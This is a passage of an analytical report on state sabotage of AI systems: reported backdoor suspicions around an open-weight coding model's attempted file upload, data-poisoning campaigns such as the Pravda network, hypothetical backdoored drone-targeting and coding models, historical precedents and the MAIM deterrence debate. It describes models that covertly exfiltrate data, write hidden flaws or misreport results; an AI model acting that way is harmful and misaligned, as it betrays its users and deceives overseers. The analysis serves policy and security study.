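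When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published its raw test records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. One researcher who had been sceptical studied the records and found strong evidence that the model could invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions.

Check Point, another cybersecurity company, replayed the moment of the attempted upload 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Replays are useful because they start from the situation in which the model misbehaved, where the chance of another attempt may be far higher than one in 100,000. But even if a behaviour never appears in 64 independent replays, its true rate from that starting point could be as high as about 4.6%. The number of times a model repeats an action also can't show, on its own, whether the developer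 meant to teach it that action.

Cohere gave two possible explanations for the upload attempt it reported: harmless remnants of training environments or a deliberate "call home" mechanism. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere said nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could say which was right. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, and neither Cohere's post nor the first detailed press report included a response from it.

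Alibaba could make the innocent explanation much more convincing by showing that its training environments used the same storage addresses. It would also matter who controls the address, because Alibaba Cloud rents space to customers and an address there may not belong to Alibaba.

Both companies that investigated have a commercial interest in the results. Cohere competes with Qwen and markets its models to governments as "sovereign AI", so it could gain if officials became wary of free Chinese alternatives. Check Point sells security products for AI agents. Because of these interests, the test records deserve more weight than the headlines, but the tests shouldn't be dismissed. Cohere published its records, which let critics check its claims.

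### Washington removes DeepSeek

On 19 October 2026, a week before Cohere announced its finding, the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the order took effect on 24 July, when the department's secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed it, so neither Hirundo's October results nor Cohere's can have influenced the decision.

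The order also bars the agencies from buying DeepSeek products, and it covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's technology. It does not apply to the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, which come under separate authorities. Agencies can apply for exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year.

Most of the department's stated reasons concern data rather than backdoors. DeepSeek stores users' information in China and sends their prompts and the model's answers to servers there. The department also said Chinese law gives the government extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order describes the models themselves as possibly containing malware or other vulnerabilities, and cites research that found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone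 app.

An insecure phone app is poor evidence about a model's weights. Developers write the app's code separately, and someone who runs the model on their own computer may never install the app. The order also covers tools that American companies build on DeepSeek's weights and run in the United States, but the concern about servers in China applies much less to them. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* rightly describes the department's reasons as risks, not as public findings that DeepSeek had transferred government data or deliberately embedded malware.

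A government doesn't need proof of sabotage to stop buying a product, and it may have secret evidence. But US agencies have made more specific public accusations against Chinese AI companies. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Alibaba and four others in a warning about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. That is an accusation of theft, and the order against DeepSeek contains no comparable public accusation of sabotage.

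### The Pravda network

The clearest apparent attempt to influence AI systems through public text comes from Russia. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed part of the network and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

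The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites were awkward to use and seemed to attract few human readers, the group suspected that the articles were meant for the software that collects text for AI models. It called this "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the strategy was working. It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Its prompts ranged from neutral questions to requests from someone who wanted to spread the falsehood. NewsGuard, too, has a commercial interest, since it sells data on false claims to AI companies.

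Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites. The references mostly appeared when the question concerned an obscure claim that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They attribute the references to a shortage of other sources rather than successful manipulation of the chatbots.

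The two studies used different chatbots and different questions, so both sets of numbers may be right. A tester who asks mainly about the network's own false claims, sometimes with leading questions, will find more of those claims in the answers. Ordinary users probably ask such questions less often.

Neither result shows that Pravda's text changed a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and they can repeat a Pravda article they find there without having trained on it. Removing the site from the search results would fix that immediately. To detect an effect on training, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare versions of a model trained with and without the network's articles.

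The evidence on Pravda also has different gaps from the evidence in the coding cases. There is reasonable evidence that people aligned with Moscow produced the text, though the involvement of a company in Crimea doesn't prove that the Russian government was responsible. They plausibly intended to influence AI, but this is mostly inferred from the volume of text and the lack of readers. There is also no trigger, so if the articles did affect a model's training, the result would be the general political bias that Banerjee and Aarne treat as the mildest form of subversion.

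### China's suspicions of American technology

Chinese officials have similar fears about the United States. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that the company had designed to sell in China under American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for exported chips to include location tracking. It also claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or remote off-switches.

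The regulator published no test in which an H20 reported its location or shut down on command. Its best public evidence was the debate in Washington, where members of Congress had proposed a law in May 2025 that would require exporters to ensure that advanced chips could verify their location. The proposal made it reasonable to suspect that the US government might want such a feature in future chips, but it doesn't show that Nvidia had secretly built one into existing chips. Even if Nvidia had built in a way to disable chips from abroad, that would not be a backdoor in an AI model.

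Like the Western testers, the Chinese government had interests of its own. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it was negotiating with Washington over trade at the time. But it also had reason to worry about American sabotage, given precedents such as Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel.

In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, issued a public warning about poisoned training data. It stated that if false text made up 0.01% of a model's training data, the model's harmful output would rise by 11.2%, and that 0.001% would raise it by 7.2%. These figures appear to come from experiments with medical misinformation in small models, so they may not apply to every kind of false text. For backdoors, the share may matter less than the ministry implied,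 since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with an even smaller share of poisoned data.

The ministry described a danger but gave no public example of a foreign state poisoning a Chinese model. An American operation would probably have to poison a Chinese model or go through chips, software or open-weight models, because Chinese regulators have blocked the most direct route, which is to offer a backdoored American model in China. They must approve every generative AI service offered in the country, and Help Net Security reports that they have approved no leading American model.

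Chinese researchers could run Hirundo's test in reverse by asking American open-weight models to write software for Chinese and American defence contractors, and then attacking that software. Weaker code for the Chinese contractor would be as ambiguous as Qwen3-Coder's weaker code for the American one, since safety training might have made the models less helpful to a foreign military.

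## What could a state do with a backdoor that other sabotage could not?

A backdoor lets a state harm a rival at a chosen moment, or harm only chosen victims, while the rival goes on trusting the system. Bombing a data centre or cutting its power does more certain damage, but the rival notices at once and starts repairs. Quietly spoiling a training run may go unnoticed, but the attacker can't save the effect for a crisis. Backdoors are unreliable, so they mainly suit a state that needs secrecy and also wants to choose the moment or the victim.

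### Six kinds of sabotage

The table compares four ways of tampering with a model and two ways of attacking the site where it runs. Precision is how well the attacker can confine the harm to the intended victim.

| Option | Secrecy | Can the victim undo it? | Precision | Dependence on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly degrading a training run | High, if the result looks like an ordinary disappointment | Yes, by training again | One developer | The attacker must act during training |
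| Triggered failure in a weapon or sensor | High until first use | The model, yes; battlefield losses, no | High | Very high |
| Flaws written by a coding model | High at first, lower as flaws accumulate | Slowly, because the flaws outlast the model | Moderate | Low for spying, high for a coordinated attack |
| Secret loyalty | Unknown | Hard, because the model may have influenced many decisions | Depends on the model's judgement | Low |
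| Cyberattack on power or cooling | The culprit may stay hidden, but the outage won't | Usually | One site | High |
| Physical attack | Very low | Slowly and at great cost | One site and the people near it | Low |

Degrading a training run works best when the damage is small. A developer whose new model is slightly worse than expected may blame the data or the method and spend months fixing the wrong thing. The attacker benefits straight away and needs no trigger. But the rival still has its previous model, so the attacker can only delay its progress.

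Iran's nuclear programme has suffered two cruder kinds of attack, an explosion and a power cut. The explosion, at Natanz in July 2020, destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a blackout at the Natanz enrichment plant in April 2021. Cutting the power would probably do less harm to an AI developer. Centrifuges spin so fast that a sudden loss of power can wreck them, but most computers can restart. A developer that regularly saves copies of a model in training would lose only the work since the last copy.

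Bombs destroy chips, which are expensive and slow to replace, but the model's weights may survive on a computer elsewhere. Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the thesis that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, treat physical attack as a last resort.

A backdoor is hard to take back, even though it looks like the most reversible form of sabotage because the attacker can decide never to trigger it. If the two governments settled their dispute, the attacker would still have a backdoor in the other's systems, and might have to confess to get it removed.

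### A drone that ignores marked targets

Suppose a state has corrupted the software that a rival's attack drones use to recognise vehicles, so that the drones ignore any vehicle with a certain marking. The state gains some protection for its own vehicles, and perhaps a larger advantage if the rival has bought these drones instead of other weapons.

In peacetime the attacker only has to keep the trigger marking secret and find out whether the rival still uses the same software. The attacker's job is hardest just before a war, when crews have to mark hundreds or thousands of vehicles. If they start too early, the rival may photograph the marking and wonder what it is for, but if they wait too long, some units will go into battle without it.

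Once fighting starts, the secret may not last long. Suppose that the drones normally destroy 80% of the vehicles they attack. The chance of three failures in a row would be

0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1%. A rival with good records could soon see that something was wrong, although it might suspect jamming or bad weather first. The backdoor would be most valuable in the first hours of a war, before the rival could compare results and switch to other weapons.

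If the rival discovered the backdoor before the war, the attacker could end up worse off than if it had never planted it. The rival could secretly replace the software with a new model trained to look for the marking. Its drones would then pick out the vehicles the attacker most wanted to protect. The attacker could not easily learn of the change, because testing the backdoor might reveal it.

The backdoor could also harm people outside the conflict. A drone that passes over a marked vehicle may attack an unmarked one nearby, which could belong to a civilian or to an ally that the state behind the backdoor never gave the marking. Other countries may have bought the same drone, and their enemies could use the marking against them.

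A state can also fool drones without altering their software. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* describes a hypothetical adversary that finds a pattern that makes a drone misidentify the adversary's vehicles. Using decoys requires even less knowledge of the drone. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), by Peter Singer and Tye Graham, describes a Chinese exercise in which one side set out dummy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the decoys for real units, and its guns revealed their positions by firing. That side had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the referees stopped the exercise.

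A backdoor's one advantage over camouflage is that the attacker chooses the marking instead of having to search for a weakness the drone already has. But camouflage requires no spy in the rival's laboratory, and an army can change it after every battle, so paint and decoys look like the better investment for most purposes.

### A coding model that weakens a rival's software

Achieving the effect of a corrupted coding model by other means would be expensive. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese intelligence has already spent billions finding flaws in American software and planting more, but each target takes separate work, and defenders often repair the flaws before they can be used. Once a corrupted coding agent is writing flaws into new software, Chinese operatives launch a coordinated attack and gain control of financial, military and industrial systems.

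The scenario passes quickly over a difficult step, which is that the attacker has to find the new flaws. Suppose that the agent writes a million programs for American organisations. Without the backdoor, 20% would have been vulnerable, about the rate that CrowdStrike measured for DeepSeek R1 on ordinary requests. The backdoor raises this to 21%. It creates 10,000 more vulnerable programs, but the attacker could already have broken into 200,000. Of all the vulnerable programs, the backdoor accounts for

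10,000 ÷ 210,000 ≈ 4.8%.

When ordinary AI-written code is already so insecure, a subtle backdoor adds little. It would be much more useful if it produced flaws in carefully reviewed software that is normally secure, or flaws that the attacker could recognise from outside. But a recognisable flaw also makes investigators' work easier once they have found a few examples.

The damage from discovery depends on whose model it was. In the scenario, the agent is American, and after the discovery the United States has to rewrite years of infrastructure while Chinese software companies gain customers abroad. If the agent had been Chinese, discovery would probably have ruined its maker's foreign business and hurt other Chinese companies. Washington removed DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies without publicly accusing the company of sabotage, and many governments would go further if they had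 proof.

The attacker can't keep the damage inside the target country. A trigger can limit the backdoor to code written for American organisations, but those organisations sell and share their software, so a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Shanghai might run it. The attacker also can't reserve the flaws for its own use, because criminals and other governments look for the same weaknesses. Deleting the model would not remove the flaws from programs already in use.

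### What Stuxnet, fast16 and Crypto AG achieved

No one has published measurements of what a state has gained from a backdoor in an AI model, so the best evidence comes from older operations that worked in similar ways. The most famous is Stuxnet, which reached the computers at Natanz in 2007. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that Stuxnet damaged centrifuges while the operators saw false readings that looked normal. Its makers wanted to gain time for negotiations by causing slow damage that engineers couldn't trace. It escaped detection for three years and was discovered only after it had spread beyond Natanz and made other computers crash.

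Experts still disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported internal American estimates of a delay of 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence for a serious delay was weak, and that Stuxnet might even have helped Iran on balance.

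Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The number of broken centrifuges is a poor guide to lost time if the plant was replacing old machines and adding new ones. The delay is the difference between what Iran achieved and what it would have achieved without Stuxnet, and nobody can observe the latter. If a rival's next AI model were disappointing, a saboteur might likewise never know whether the sabotage was the reason.

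*Zero Day* reports that Stuxnet went on undermining Iran's nuclear programme after its discovery because Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment. A state that found one backdoor might likewise distrust its clean models. But the delay Stuxnet caused did not settle the dispute. Israel later assassinated Iranian nuclear scientists and the United States bombed major nuclear facilities, as PBS's *Strike on Iran* recounts.

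A less famous piece of malware, fast16, more closely resembles an AI backdoor. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) is the first public analysis of the malware, whose makers compiled its main parts in 2005. It altered the results of specialised engineering software and spread through a local network so that engineers who repeated a calculation on another machine would get the same wrong answer.

Symantec's *Fast16* identifies two of the programs that the malware targeted, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which simulate crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with full simulations of high explosives. The main change began when the simulated material reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium reaches only when an implosion bomb compresses it. Engineers who used the same programs to simulate a car crash would have got correct results.

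In one version of the payload, the reported pressure fell from its true value at a density of 30 towards 1% of that value at 60. If it fell in a straight line, the share of the true pressure that engineers saw at a density *d* was

1 − 0.99 × (*d* − 30) ÷ 30.

The reading would be about 3% too low at a density of 31 and about 10% too low at 33. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a drop of 1% to 5% unusual. By this formula, the error would exceed 5% at a density of about 31.5, so the tampering would have been easier to notice in simulations that went well beyond that density.

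Even with this control over the numbers, the attackers could not be sure what the engineers would conclude from them. Albright thinks the engineers would have believed their designs were failing and wasted time on needless changes. In Symantec's test, however, the altered simulation showed the material compressing more than it really would, which might have made a design look better than it was. Symantec found that the attackers had built in support for about ten versions of the targeted software, apparently over several years. One of the additions was for an older version, perhaps because the engineers had noticed something odd and gone back to it.

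The operation therefore seems to have needed a steady supply of intelligence about the target. Nobody outside the operation knows how much delay it caused, or whether the victims ever found the malware. The evidence about who made the malware is indirect. A leaked tool from the US National Security Agency (NSA) contained an instruction for operators to ignore fast16 if they came across it, which suggests that the agency or an ally was responsible. Albright considers Iran the likely target, though he can't exclude North Korea or Syria.

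A backdoored AI research assistant could slightly misreport the results of certain experiments. This would combine the narrow trigger of a backdoor with the slow effect of a degraded training run, and the rival might give up a promising method without suspecting sabotage.

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, is a better precedent for an exported model. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and its German and Swiss partners revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies rigged its products to let them read customers' messages. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and in the 1980s roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers decoded came from its machines. The CIA remained an owner until 2018.

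The rigging of Crypto's machines was spying rather than sabotage, which helps to explain why it lasted. The machines worked, so customers saw no failures to make them suspicious. A backdoored model that quietly passed on information could be just as useful, whereas one that disabled a weapon might work only once. But the Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto's machines, so the operation revealed much less about the two rivals that mattered most to Washington. Iran also arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months.

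### Who has argued for poisoning a rival's AI?

In June 2025 Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposed that the United States corrupt the data that rivals such as China and Russia use to train military AI. His article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), is his own argument and not official policy. He wants this done as a covert action that the president approves and Congress is told about. In one of his examples, the corrupted data makes a drone misidentify American vehicles.

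Conti thinks a recruited engineer inside the rival's programme would offer the best chance of success, although this is the hardest and riskiest method. He expects corrupted data to make mistakes more likely, but not certain. He thinks a larger benefit might come from doubt, because commanders who no longer trusted their targeting software might go back to slower human decisions.

He also warns that rivals could do the same to the United States, which he considers particularly vulnerable because its military uses open, commercial and foreign data. He adds that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. Given these warnings, his conclusion that the United States could shape a future battlefield "without direct confrontation or overt escalation" is too confident, since escalation would also depend on how the rival responded.

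Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* repeats much of Conti's argument but says the American military already uses the tactic. Conti offers no evidence of that. He writes about what the United States should do and what he thinks its laws would allow.

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, had discussed poisoning China's training data a year earlier, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They mainly examined whether it could be legal, and wrote that they were not advocating it. One precedent they cite is the Farewell Dossier, an American operation of the early 1980s that supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software and, they write, eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. But the story of a pipeline explosion comes mainly from a former US official's memoir, and others have disputed it.

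A commentary in Breaking Defense (2021) reports that officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) often describe the American military as vulnerable to data poisoning. They have called data integrity the "Achilles' heel" of the American plan to link all its forces in one network. The commentary recommends that the United States invest in ways to exploit the weaknesses of Chinese military AI. It also cites a study by the same researchers, in which none of the 350 unclassified Chinese military contracts focused on resilient networks or secure datasets.

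More recent Chinese writing treats an enemy's AI as a set of targets. According to Defense One, *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, described three of them in May 2025:

- data, which an attacker can corrupt with false examples or misleading signals;
- algorithms, which an attacker can confuse with inputs that exploit their weak points;
- computing power, which an attacker can bomb, hack or overload.

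The newspaper recommended attacking all three at once. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists backdoors, data pollution and adversarial inputs among the non-destructive methods.

This is good evidence that Chinese strategists have thought about backdoors, but weak evidence that China has planned to use one. Singer and Graham mostly describe battlefield deception, such as decoys, coatings and electronic noise, and mention backdoors as a single item in a list. Published military writing also mixes doctrine, research and personal opinion. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, warns that even establishing how far either military has got in developing and adopting AI is difficult.

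The PLA is also preparing its officers for AI that gives bad advice. *PLA Daily* has warned commanders against depending on AI, and recommends war games in which they practise spotting and overriding its mistakes. Such training would make an American backdoor less useful even if nobody found it, at least where a person has time to check the AI's advice.

### Would it be better to steal the model?

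A state that can tamper with a rival's model can often steal it too, and theft may look like the better option. A stolen model works immediately and needs no trigger. The thief can use it in its own weapons and laboratories, and the victim may never notice the theft. The state could instead build a better model of its own, which takes longer but brings lasting benefits and no risk of retaliation for sabotage. On this view, stealing or building a model is a better use of engineers and spies than spending years on a backdoor.

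Neither stealing a rival's model nor developing better ones faster weakens the rival's own systems. A country that copies its enemy's targeting model still faces drones that work. The copy also goes out of date unless the thief can steal the next version or has the chips and skilled people to improve it. Outbuilding the rival also requires chips and skilled people, and the state with the strongest motive for sabotage may well be short of them.

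Hoffman (2021) argued in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* that attackers may need to break into a rival's network long before they attack, while a system is still in development. Once inside, they could look for an existing flaw in the system, sabotage its development to create one, or do both. They could also steal a copy to practise on.

But the two aims conflict once the attacker is inside, because planting a backdoor leaves more to find than reading files does. Let *p* be the chance that the backdoor works and *B* what it would then be worth. Let *q* be the added chance that planting it exposes the attacker's access, and *I* the value of the intelligence that the attacker would lose. Leaving retaliation aside, the backdoor is worth planting only if

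*p* × *B* > *q* × *I*.

In the invented example of the five conditions, *p* was 8.4%. If *q* were 30%, the backdoor would have to be worth more than

0.30 ÷ 0.084 ≈ 3.6

times as much as the intelligence. A state that expected a long peace would probably choose to keep reading. One that expected a war might accept the risk, since it could lose its access when the fighting started anyway, but it would have to make that choice early enough for the backdoor to get into the systems that the rival would fight with.

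## Would the threat of sabotage restrain an AI race or speed it up?

The threat of sabotage could restrain a race if governments held back because they expected their most ambitious AI projects to fail. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that the United States and China would deter each other in this way. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Critics expect both sides to sabotage each other and keep racing. Backdoors also fit the theory badly, because they work only if the rival doesn't know about them, and a rival can't be deterred by a threat it doesn't know about.

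### The case for MAIM

The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate it in answer to their critics. It has five premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
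2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully.
3. A small lead could quickly become a huge one if AI systems took over AI research entirely, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion".
4. The same process could leave the developer unable to control what it had built, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.
5. States are able to sabotage such projects, because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

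By this reasoning, a rival is dangerous both if it succeeds and if it loses control of its AI. This differs from an ordinary arms race, in which a rival's failed weapon is usually good news.

Critics mostly doubt the third premise. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that China has been only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it fell further back. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that it will have little effect.

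Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then attack, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, because he counts the second claim as true only if the attacks themselves cause a delay that long. He describes the 25% as the chance of that delay, but it is the chance that the delay occurs and Washington also backs down. All three probabilities behind it are personal estimates, but the difference matters because a state can slow its rival without persuading it to stop.

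Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to increase the pressure in stages:

- spying to find out what the rival is building;
- covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run;
- open cyberattacks;
- physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies;
- wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Planting a backdoor would count as covert sabotage. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down and shows that the saboteur is serious before anyone fires a missile.

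MAIM's supporters accept that keeping this stable would take some effort. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, explain how they would respond and accept inspections. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Most unusually, they want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, because MAIM requires both countries to remain somewhat vulnerable.

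### Threatening with something secret

A state can display its missiles to deter a rival, but it can't display a backdoor, because the rival would then search for it, retrain the model or switch to another one. If the state says nothing, the backdoor may still work one day, but the rival has no reason to slow down in the meantime.

Delaney suggests a way around this. China might plant trojans in American training runs, "or claim that they have done so", and American officials might then be afraid to use their own models for sensitive work. The officials would struggle to disprove the claim, because nobody can yet show that a large language model contains no backdoor.

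The trouble is that a state that had planted nothing could say the same. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that China has backdoored their newest model. They expect China to announce it if this is true, and to bluff half the time if it isn't. After hearing the announcement, they should put the chance at

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

If they expected China to bluff every time, the announcement would tell them nothing and the figure would stay at 10%.

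A demonstration would be more convincing. China could prove its ability without identifying a current target by revealing a backdoor in an American model no longer in use. But this would also expose some of its methods, which the developer could use to search newer models. A state can also gain a reputation for sabotage when someone exposes an old operation, as happened with Stuxnet.

A general reputation for sabotage could frighten a rival without revealing a particular backdoor, but the fear might not make the rival stop. Deterrence depends on the rival being able to avoid harm by holding back. A government that already suspects its models gains little by halting its next project, because any existing backdoor would remain and the saboteur can't easily prove that it has removed one. A more natural response would be to vet staff, check training data and stop using outside software. These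 measures would take time and money, but they would also make further sabotage harder.

Fear of sabotage would probably do more to discourage governments from using a model than from building one. Delaney points out that a decisive advantage depends on using AI for military purposes. A government that distrusted its best model might still use it for research, where people could check the results, but keep it away from weapons. Winning the race would then bring a smaller advantage, though perhaps still one large enough to race for.

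Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project regardless of who the saboteur would be. This is partly right, since investors and officials may hesitate to fund a project they expect to fail. But a government that doesn't know who is attacking its project doesn't know whose demands to meet to end the attacks. A state that wants its threats to work would do better to rely on a capability its rival already knows about, such as cyberattacks on data centres, and keep backdoors in case the threats fail.

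### Can a state tell when to act?

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how far the other's AI has advanced. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, describes two ways to misjudge this. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and fear that it was racing to build superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new model design that mattered more. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

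Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would worry about hidden progress even without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce mistakes. David Abecassis finds this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, that gives only his own views. He points out that states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when sabotage is justified.

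Ordinary espionage might break the circle, especially while companies' security is as poor as Hendrycks and Khoja say. But spies would then have to supply the evidence in the early years, when governments would have the least experience judging it.

Even with perfect information, a government might not know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja name one clear trigger for action, a huge fleet of AI systems that designs the next generation without human researchers. They say that in most projections such a fleet would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Abecassis considers this trigger far too late, and notes that others think the process could move too fast for any response.

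Hendrycks and Khoja add that a vague threat can still deter. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. The comparison makes MAIM look stronger than it is, because everyone can recognise a blackout, whereas intelligence agencies might argue for months about whether people were still directing a rival's AI research.

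### Delay, retaliation and dispersal

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier copy. He also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which participants play governments and other actors. In these exercises, the American and Chinese sides have often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed AI development, but he has not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt it.

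He calls this a limited sample. The games are better evidence of how players behave than of how well sabotage would work, because the organisers' assumptions largely determine how well it works in the games.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the US think tank RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage may give a government little reason to abandon its AI project. The government would lose roughly as much by giving up the project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

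Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote this objection, reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. A determined government would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". The first point is convincing, but it implies that sabotage may only delay such a government. The second seems to depend on rivals doing something worse than sabotage. Abecassis warns that once states threaten assets unrelated to AI, MAIM becomes a more dangerous kind of deterrence that works by punishing the rival rather than making its project fail.

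The victim might also strike back. Wildeford and Delaney cite the US nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer this only indirectly, arguing that MAIM works by stopping a project early, not by retaliating for an attack, and that governments will come to see such sabotage as self-defence. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

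Finally, a state may hide an AI project that is under threat. Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI facilities, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors making them more resilient. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice. Mazarr already thinks the threat lacks credibility, because neither the United States nor its rival could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons.

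Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting AI projects against sabotage would take a lot of time and effort and make a developer less competitive. They do not address training spread across many ordinary sites. According to AI Frontiers, under the original strategy AI-assisted inspections would handle this in the distant future, using tools that don't exist yet.

Dispersing AI projects might also lead states to use backdoors instead of missiles or power cuts. A missile or power cut affects one site, but poisoned data or tampered training software can affect the model wherever its developer trains it. Backdoors are harder to detect and to use as a warning.

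### When sabotage pays

The saboteur's choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, *L* the loss it would avert and *C* the expected cost of retaliation. Sabotage pays if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that successful sabotage would avert a loss of 100, and that attempting it carries an expected loss of 20. Sabotage is worth attempting at a 40% chance of success, which averts an expected loss of 40, but not at a 10% chance, which averts only 10. The break-even chance of success is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%.

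The saboteur's expected harm from retaliation is the chance that the victim identifies it multiplied by the harm the victim then does in return. In the example, the chance might be 50% and the harm 40. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Situation | Value of sabotage | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% × 100 = 40 | 50% × 40 = 20 | Yes |
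| The rival hardens its project | 10% × 100 = 10 | 50% × 40 = 20 | No |
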